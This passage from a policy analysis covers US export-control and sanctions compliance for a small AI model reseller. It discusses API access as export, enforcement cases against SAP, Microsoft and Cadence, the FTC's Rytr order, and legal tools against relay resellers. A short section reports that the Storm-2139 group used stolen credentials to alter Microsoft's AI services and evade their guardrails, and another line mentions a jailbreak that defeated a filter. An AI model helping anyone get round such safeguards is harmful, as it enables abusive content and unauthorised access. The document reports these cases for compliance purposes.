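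It is also unclear how to measure a shared pool. Suppose a host runs 1,000 H100s abroad and Chinese companies account for 10% of the work, spread across all the chips:

| Method | TPP | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Count the Chinese customers' share of the work | 1.6 million | No |
| Count every chip that serves them | 15.8 million | Yes |

Counting only the Chinese customers' share of the computing power seems closer to the rule's purpose, since the other 90% goes to other customers. But an operator would need good records of each customer's use to rely on that method. Until Commerce clarifies the point, a cautious operator might put its Chinese customers on separate machines.

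A rough estimate shows how much text the threshold would represent. Answering with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion operations per token. If 759 H100s achieve 20% of their maximum speed, they can process:

759 × 989 trillion × 0.2 ÷ 16 billion ≈ 9.4 million tokens a second

That is about 810 billion tokens a day. A larger model would process far fewer on the same chips, but a vendor of Marlpit's size still wouldn't sell that much to Chinese customers by accident.

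When Marlpit resells the closed model, it doesn't own or rent the chips. The developer or a cloud company runs them, usually for so many customers that Marlpit's share is negligible. The November rule therefore gives Marlpit little reason to refuse a Chinese-owned customer for the closed model, but if that model were Claude, Anthropic's regional terms would require Marlpit to refuse.

### The 50% affiliates rule

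The November rule concerns a customer's ultimate parent. Another Commerce rule, the affiliates rule, concerns owners on the Entity List or certain other restricted-party lists. Before the affiliates rule, a legally separate subsidiary was generally not subject to its parent's listing, though the connection was a red flag.

Commerce introduced the affiliates rule in September 2025. It extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties combined. If two listed companies each owned 25% of a customer, the restrictions would apply to that customer even if it wasn't listed itself. A known listed owner with a smaller stake was still a red flag, and an exporter that couldn't work out the percentage had to resolve the question or apply for a licence.

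After a trade agreement with China, Commerce suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. The rule applies again unless Commerce has extended the suspension, so a vendor should check the current regulations before relying on an extension.

For Marlpit, the rule matters mainly when a customer downloads weights, because the Entity List restricts the supply of items. If the Irish firm's Shanghai owner were on the Entity List, and Commerce applied restrictions to majority-owned companies as the Treasury does, the restrictions would also cover the Irish firm, and Marlpit might need a licence to let it download a fine-tuned model.

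The Treasury's 50% test already applies to everything Marlpit sells, so the operations manager has to ask about ownership anyway. Searching the Commerce lists for the same owners takes a few more minutes and avoids changing the procedure each time Commerce suspends or restores its own 50% rule.

### The dispute over API access

Whether API access should count as an export matters more to small vendors than the chip threshold does, because counting it could bring every foreign user under the regulations. In June, the Commerce Department issued a directive that treated API access as an export, then withdrew it, apparently before any court had ruled on it.

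The argument for control runs roughly as follows:

1. Export controls exist to keep dangerous capabilities away from foreign adversaries.
2. A user can get many of a model's capabilities through an API without ever holding the weights.
3. A control on weights alone would therefore leave those capabilities available.
4. The company that runs the model can refuse a request or close an account, so it has the means to comply.

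The second premise is strongest for tasks such as writing exploit code, where the danger is in the model's reply. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network needs working code and has little use for the model's weights. The premise is weaker for a government that wants to modify a model or run it in secret, because it can't do either through an API.

The fourth premise is doubtful for resellers because a vendor can close an account but often can't tell whom to exclude. As relays have shown, the people a developer most wants to keep out may also be the most willing to use someone else's account. A licence requirement could therefore shut out Legion's Canadian employees while a determined intelligence agency bought access through a stolen key.

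Critics also object on legal grounds that an export normally involves sending something, and a remote user never receives the model. Mayer Brown points out that companies have relied on the three advisory opinions for years and that the bureau still had them on its website after the June letter. Commerce can change its interpretation, but doing so suddenly in a letter to one company gives everyone else little guidance on what is lawful.

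Calling the model "technology" raises a further problem. Under the 2018 Act, technology means information necessary for the development, production or use of some other item, and the June letter didn't identify that item. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, so it almost certainly wasn't written with Claude in mind.

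Congress may settle the question of authority through the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 Act to let Commerce regulate remote access to items subject to the export regulations. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that Commerce doesn't have this power yet. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already claims. The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026, when Nanos and colleagues listed it as pending.

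The bill would authorize Commerce to write controls, but Commerce would still have to decide which items and users they covered, so Marlpit might not need a licence as soon as the bill passed. A rule limited to large amounts of rented computing power would hardly affect Marlpit, but a rule covering each foreign person's access to a listed model could stop Marlpit from reselling that model.

The ability to cut off access is also an argument against using export controls for ordinary API sales. Nobody can recall an exported chip or file of weights, so it makes sense to decide in advance who may have it. A model's operator can stop the next request, and may be able to block only the dangerous ones. Blocking requests suits the problem of exploit code better than a nationality test, which would admit an American criminal and exclude a Canadian lawyer. Blocking fails when nobody recognises the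 request in time, or when a jailbreak defeats the filter, as reportedly happened before the June letter.

The case against treating all API access as an export is therefore stronger, given the present law and how little resellers can realistically check. There is a better case for some control over a few unusually dangerous models. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish technical criteria for such models under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that aren't yet on the main control list. Marlpit still couldn't establish the nationality of 30,000 pharmacy customers, but it could check whether a model was listed under 0Y521 before selling it to them.

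## What published enforcement actions show

The closest precedents for a firm like Marlpit involve ordinary business software. SAP, Microsoft and Cadence all supplied customers that US law barred them from serving, and US agencies published detailed accounts of how it happened. All three are large companies with lawyers and compliance staff, so even a well-funded firm can miss fairly simple checks.

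### SAP's sales to Iran

Between 2010 and 2017, the German business software company SAP and its overseas partners released software, upgrades and patches to users in Iran more than 20,000 times, according to the Department of Justice's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of its Software Products*. Most of the downloads went to 14 companies that SAP's partners in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia knew were Iranian-controlled front companies.

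SAP didn't check where the downloads were going until 2015, although the company that delivered them could have done so earlier. SAP's internal auditors warned in 2006 that it didn't check IP addresses, and they repeated the finding in 2007, 2010 and 2014, according to OFAC (2021), the Treasury office that administers sanctions.

SAP had other warnings. Some of its partners advertised their Iranian business on their own websites. Between 2011 and 2016, whistleblowers told SAP that Iranian front companies were buying its software. SAP failed to investigate these claims properly, and later found that they were true.

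SAP's cloud business is more like an AI vendor's. From 2011, SAP bought several cloud companies in the United States, found that they had weak sanctions checks or none, and let them keep operating separately. About 2,360 people in Iran used their services. OFAC counted eight sales of cloud subscriptions to customers outside Iran that gave access to people inside it. Treasury treated this access as a prohibited service, so Marlpit couldn't defend a similar sale by citing Commerce's opinion that remote use isn't an export.

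SAP reported the violations itself and paid $8.43 million. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2021) notes that $3.29 million of this went to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and also covered the $2.13 million Treasury penalty. SAP surrendered the other $5.14 million, its gain from the sales, to the Justice Department. It also spent more than $27 million on better controls, blocked downloads from embargoed countries, dropped the partners involved and dismissed five employees. It had to send BIS audit reports for three years.

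OFAC advises software companies to check IP addresses, especially if they reach end users through resellers or customers. It also says a compliance programme should suit a company's "size and sophistication", so it presumably wouldn't expect Marlpit to match SAP's budget. But Marlpit would find it hard to explain why it ignored location data it already had. That data doesn't cover the pharmacy chatbot's users, so Marlpit would have to require the chatbot firm to block visitors from embargoed countries.

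### Microsoft's unseen customers

Between July 2012 and April 2019, Microsoft supplied about $12.1 million of software and services in 1,339 apparent sanctions violations. OFAC (2023) lists customers in Cuba, Iran, Syria, Russia and Crimea, but 1,252 of the violations fell under the sanctions on Russia over Ukraine.

Microsoft sold much of this software through resellers. In Russia, its staff helped find customers and negotiate bulk deals, but a reseller agreed the final price, signed the supply contract and collected the money. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary then billed the reseller. In some sales programmes, Microsoft never obtained complete or accurate information about the end customer, even though the customer later activated the software through Microsoft's systems.

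Even when Microsoft had a customer's name, its screening could miss a match with the Treasury's sanctions list. It didn't look for sanctioned parties' names in Cyrillic or Chinese, although many customers gave their details in those scripts. It also missed unlisted companies owned by sanctioned parties. Microsoft kept customers' names, addresses and tax numbers in different databases and didn't combine them. It was also sometimes slow to check existing customers against names newly added to the list.

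After the Treasury sanctioned the Russian company Stroygazmontazh in 2014, Microsoft's screening led it to reject a Stroygazmontazh subsidiary as a customer. Some employees of Microsoft Russia got around the screening by giving the subsidiary a pseudonym, and arranged the orders anyway.

Microsoft discovered the violations when it decided to review its past sales, and it reported them. The investigation needed more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers. BIS's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023) announced the total, which allows for Commerce crediting part of what Microsoft paid the Treasury:

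$2,980,266 + $624,013 − $276,382 ≈ $3.33 million

Microsoft closed the sanctioned customers' accounts and deactivated their licence keys. It also began screening customers continuously, not only at purchase, and set up an investigative team that works in 16 foreign languages. Marlpit could screen continuously and cheaply, since software can check 400 customers against the sanctions lists every night. It couldn't set up a similar team, but it could ask foreign customers for their registered name in the original script.

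### Cadence and the customer with two names

Cadence sells software and hardware for designing computer chips. In February 2015, the Commerce Department put China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university, on the Entity List because it was using American components in supercomputers. Cadence's export control officer told colleagues about the listing the same day.

Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university, NUDT, under the name Central South CAD Center (CSCC). In May 2015, its head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use NUDT only in Chinese characters, because "the subject [was] too sensitive". Employees installed equipment on the university's campus. According to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the company made at least 59 illegal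 exports by September 2020.

Cadence then ended its business with CSCC but agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip company with close links to both CSCC and the university. BIS counted two further violations from this transfer and said Cadence "knew or had reason to know" that the two customers were linked. Cadence stopped supplying Phytium in early 2021 after an internal review, and Commerce added Phytium to the Entity List that April.

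The officer's warning in 2015 was correct, but it had little effect because sales staff, who earned commission, hid the customer's identity from the people responsible for compliance. Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence’s $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks* adds that Cadence had only one export control officer. Marlpit also relies on one person, but its operations manager has 400 customers to track and sits near everyone who sells to them.

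Cadence did not report the sales voluntarily, and the Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how investigators found out about them. In July 2025, the company agreed to plead guilty. The Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2025) set a fine of $72.5 million, forfeiture of the $45.3 million the sales brought in and three years' probation. BIS imposed a civil penalty of more than $95 million. After each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, the company owed more than $140 million in total.

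According to an analysis on Mondaq, Cadence admitted that it had "reason to know" where its exports were going, which meets the export rules' broad definition of knowledge. The criminal charge was harder to prove because it required Cadence to have acted knowingly and wilfully. A small vendor that overlooked an obvious alias would therefore be more at risk of a civil penalty than a conviction.

### The price of not reporting

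The last row of the table compares one penalty in each case with the most the law allowed.

| | SAP | Microsoft | Cadence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations ended | January 2018 | April 2019 | February 2021 |
| Agencies announced the outcome | April 2021 | April 2023 | July 2025 |
| Did the company report itself? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total paid | $8.4 million | $3.3 million | More than $140 million |
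| One penalty and its maximum | Treasury: $2.1 million of $56.0 million (3.8%) | Treasury: $3.0 million of $404.6 million (0.7%) | Criminal fine: $72.5 million of $90.6 million (80%) |

Self-reporting explains only part of the difference between the Cadence and SAP penalties. Cadence supplied chip-design tools to a military university, and its staff knew who the customer was. But SAP's managers also knew about some of the sales to Iran, and the Justice Department said SAP's penalties would have been "far worse" if it hadn't come forward.

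Ignoring a warning seems to increase the penalty OFAC sets. When a company reports its own case and OFAC considers it "non-egregious", the starting penalty depends on the value of the sales. Microsoft's starting penalty was $5.96 million, which OFAC halved. SAP's was $1.32 million, which OFAC raised by 62%. OFAC didn't specify how much each factor changed the penalty, but its first criticism of SAP was that the company had failed to act on years of audits.

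It would still be a mistake for a small vendor to avoid auditing itself because an audit leaves a written record of what the company knew. Microsoft could report its violations only because it had looked for them, and deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence under the export rules. A better policy for Marlpit would be to limit its audits to what it has the resources to fix.

### Gaps that recur

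Most of the failures in these cases have a cheap equivalent of the missing check.

| Gap | Where it occurred | What Marlpit could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody identified the end customer | Microsoft's sales through resellers; SAP's cloud services | Ask customers which countries their users are in, and require them to block embargoed ones |
| The company could check locations but didn't | SAP, until 2015 | Block embargoed countries' IP addresses at sign-up and on each request |
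| Nobody traced the owners | Microsoft's unlisted subsidiaries; SAP's front companies | Ask for the owners' names and search the lists for those too |
| A customer used another name or script | Cadence; Microsoft | Record the original-script name; compare addresses and tax numbers |
| Existing customers escaped new sanctions | Microsoft | Repeat the search whenever a list changes |
| Staff ignored or hid a warning | SAP; Cadence; Microsoft Russia | Record each warning and who resolved it; don't let the salesperson decide |
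| A contract moved to a linked company | Cadence | Treat the transfer as a new application |
| One part of the business had weaker checks | SAP's cloud companies | Use the same checks for resale, hosting and fine-tuning |

Tracing owners can take hours for a single customer. The other checks cost little, and none requires Marlpit to read a prompt.

Buyers' ownership has also caused confusion over AI chip sales. On 31 May 2026, Commerce issued guidance that sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China need a licence. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, infers that American firms may have made such sales illegally for more than a year. The guidance let firms keep operating chips they had already bought, which is consistent with that inference but also with the simpler explanation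 that sellers and the government had read an unclear rule differently.

### The 2026 cases over chips

The 2026 cases have mostly concerned physical goods. In February, BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Fortune (2026) reported in May that BIS had announced almost $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over chip technology for China in the previous 12 months. The Applied Materials fine accounts for 60% of that total.

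On 1 October, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). A grand jury had charged him, alleging that he smuggled servers containing advanced chips to China. Epoch AI, a research group, describes growing evidence that cloud companies have diverted chips on a large scale, and notes that prosecutors have indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro.

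The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) describes a smuggling network that allegedly put a made-up brand name on Nvidia chips, declared them as generic computer parts and misstated their destination. One defendant allegedly helped to arrange sham inspections. Customers could also lie to an AI vendor, so Marlpit shouldn't put much faith in what they write on a form about how they plan to use a model.

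Selling chips to a prohibited buyer is a much clearer offence than selling that buyer access to an AI model. A server has a serial number and a shipping address, so prosecutors can show a jury where it went. To build a similar case against an AI vendor, they would need request logs, which the vendor may have deleted. If the case did not fall under sanctions law, they might first have to persuade a judge that sending a model's reply abroad was an export.

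### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

The closest thing to a published case against a relay is a private lawsuit that Microsoft filed in a Virginia federal court in December 2024 against a group it calls Storm-2139. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft accuses the group of altering its AI services and reselling access, along with instructions for making harmful content such as nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft describes a chain of creators, providers and end users, much like the one Qian found among relays.

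The group got into customers' accounts with credentials it had found in public sources, according to The Record. Those customers were genuine, so stricter identity checks wouldn't have helped. Microsoft needed to notice when activity on a customer's account suggested that someone else was using it.

The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website connected to the group. Microsoft said the seizure helped it investigate further. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, some members blamed one another, while others published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reports that Microsoft then named four alleged developers, including one in Iran and one in the UK. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement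 agencies in the US and elsewhere.

The suit is evidence that a developer can identify some of the people behind the resale and take away their website. It is much weaker evidence that a lawsuit ends the resale, because the members in Iran and elsewhere may be beyond the court's reach and could build another site. Marlpit could hardly afford such a case. If thieves resold access through its accounts, it would do better to cancel the keys, save the logs and give them to the developer.

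### Rytr and responsibility for what customers might do

The best-known official action against a small AI vendor over what its customers could do is the case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Rytr of giving people the means to deceive consumers by offering a tool that wrote customer reviews. The law firm Hogan Lovells quotes the FTC's view that the tool's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews, and reports that some subscribers generated tens of thousands of reviews.

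Rytr settled that December without admitting liability. According to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*, the order banned the company from offering any service that generated reviews or testimonials, and required it to keep records and report to the FTC. The FTC sought to remove the tool because its complaint was about the tool itself, rather than any failure by Rytr to check who its customers were.

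A year later, the FTC set the order aside. Inside Privacy calls this the agency's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for the FTC to review earlier orders that burdened AI innovation. By then, Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024, chaired the commission.

The two commissions disagreed about when a company answers for what its customers do. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* accepts that a supplier can break the law by equipping others to deceive, and describes three situations in which this may apply:

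1. The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material.
2. The product is inherently deceptive.
3. The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use the product to break the law.

It concluded that Rytr fitted none of them. Rytr's customers wrote the reviews, and an honest customer could use the tool to draft a review and then edit it. The complaint mentioned subscribers who had produced reviews in bulk but didn't allege that anyone had published them, or that Rytr knew or should have known of any deception. Ferguson had argued that the original theory would also condemn companies that make pencils, printers and billboards.

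The pencil comparison is a good reply to the claim that a general writing tool is illegal because somebody might lie with it, but a weaker reply to the facts that worried the FTC in 2024. A pencil maker can't tell that one customer has written 10,000 reviews this month, whereas Rytr had records of that kind of use. Nobody has 10,000 experiences to review in a month, so some of those reviews must have described other people's experiences or invented ones. A marketing agency might have produced them honestly while testing drafts, but a vendor that sees so many has good reason to ask about them.

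The FTC also rejected the charge that Rytr's service was unfair. Under the law, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The 2025 commission found no adequate allegation of any injury. The 2024 commission would have needed evidence that people were likely to buy bad products, even though it could argue that an agency shouldn't have to wait until they had.

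Suppose one of Marlpit's customers uses the closed model to write 20,000 hotel reviews. Under the reasoning of 2025, the number alone probably wouldn't make Marlpit liable. If a hotel then sent Marlpit a link to 50 fake reviews and evidence connecting them to that customer, Marlpit would have reason to know what the customer was doing. Continuing to serve the customer as before would then be much riskier than it was without the complaint.

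Rytr agreed to both the original order and its removal, so no court decided which commission was right. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency as rejecting liability for a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner", but a later commission could return to the broader theory.

### Why no small vendor appears in the screening cases

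No public action appears to have penalised a small AI vendor or a relay for inadequate customer screening, though a minor settlement may have gone largely unnoticed. There are several possible reasons for the lack of known cases, and they have different implications for Marlpit.

The law rarely requires small AI vendors to screen customers. The US Commerce Department hasn't finalised its 2024 proposal on screening cloud customers, and a vendor that ignores a model developer's regional rules breaches a contract, which is for the developer to enforce. This could explain why no agency has punished a vendor for asking customers for only an email address and a bank card. It can't explain the absence of sanctions cases against small vendors, because the sanctions enforced against SAP and Microsoft apply to companies of every size.

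Violations by small vendors may also have gone undetected. SAP and Microsoft both reported their own violations, Microsoft after reviewing thousands of past transactions. A vendor with twelve employees is unlikely to start such a review, and if it deletes its logs after a few weeks, investigators may have nothing to examine.

Cases also take years to become public. In the three software cases, the announcement came 39 to 53 months after the last violation. At that pace, an AI vendor's violation that ended in December 2024 would be announced between March 2028 and May 2029. OpenRouter opened only in 2023, and most of its competitors are younger.

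Lastly, developers or agencies may have handled cases privately. A developer that catches a reseller breaking its rules can suspend the account or renegotiate the contract without announcing it. Agencies can also end a minor case with an unpublished warning letter.

Weak detection and delay seem the most likely reasons for the lack of sanctions cases, because the duty is clear and at least some vendors know very little about their customers. For other kinds of screening, the lack of cases is probably due to the lack of a duty to screen. Marlpit therefore has little reason to fear a fine for failing to collect passports, but the lack of sanctions cases doesn't mean it is safe from sanctions enforcement.

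The published cases are also a poor guide to how common each failure is. They include only violations that a company reported or an agency discovered, and agencies may prefer large defendants whose penalties deter others. Customers that vendors correctly turned away don't appear in them, so nobody can use them to calculate how often screening works.

### Legal tools against relays

Ibrahim Dagher, Kevin Xiao and Tal Feldman argue that the US government already has the tools to pursue relays, whose business they describe as illegal. They point out that these resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. Investigators should at least be able to find them easily.

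The government has been less definite. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios accused Chinese companies of copying American models and wrote that the administration would help AI companies detect the copying and would look for ways to punish those responsible (Michigan Public, 2026). In July, Tom Uren, writing in Lawfare, mocked a similar promise because it committed officials only to "exploring" measures.

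Actions against other targets suggest what the government could try, including sanctions. In September 2026, the Treasury sanctioned Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-language marketplace on Telegram that served scammers and money launderers. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that the government also seized $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets and a court authorised it to seize the Telegram channels. Xinbi's main channel went offline.

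Sanctions on a relay would make it illegal for Marlpit to sell it anything, and would give cryptocurrency exchanges a reason to freeze the relay's money. But Xinbi had processed at least $24 billion and had a central marketplace to shut down, while the relay trade consists of many small sellers. Most of the relays in Chainalysis's survey didn't accept cryptocurrency, and the US government can't easily seize a balance on WeChat Pay. A relay's operator could also open a new account with Marlpit under a name that isn't on any sanctions list.

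Prosecutors could charge people who supply stolen cards or forged identity documents to relays. Supplying these is a crime however courts rule on API access, so such charges seem the safest legally. They would also target the cheap supply that makes relays profitable. Defendants in China would be hard to reach because the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Suppliers who recruit people in other countries to pass identity checks may be easier to arrest.

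Developers could bring civil cases like Microsoft's. A court order against a website or Telegram channel can take a relay offline without anyone arresting its owner, and a relay that was offline for a week would lose customers. But the developer would have to keep bringing cases, and would have less reason to sue a relay that paid full price for its accounts.

The government could also use export controls, as Commerce tried to do with Anthropic in June. This is currently the weakest option because the law on API access is unsettled and the burden would fall first on developers and authorised vendors, which are much easier to find than relays.

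Uren objects mainly because he expects the relays' whole supply chain to be hard to dismantle. This objection is convincing against a plan to end the trade. It is less convincing against a plan to make the trade more expensive, because a supplier can't replace an arrested colleague or a frozen bank balance as quickly as a banned account.

A broader objection, also in Lawfare, is that cutting people off from American AI leads them to use alternatives. Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of OpenRouter's token traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. The article suggests that American restrictions may have sped up this growth by pushing China to build cheap models. The figures can't establish that, since the models' low prices would attract customers anyway.

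That argument applies mainly to sudden government bans on customers who had permission, such as the ban that cut Legion LegalTech off from Fable 5. A relay's customers in China never had permission, and prosecuting someone for using a stolen card wouldn't make an honest buyer in Singapore doubt American suppliers. If the authorities instead pressed vendors to refuse anyone they suspected of reselling, vendors would turn away some innocent customers, who could switch to a Chinese model the same day.
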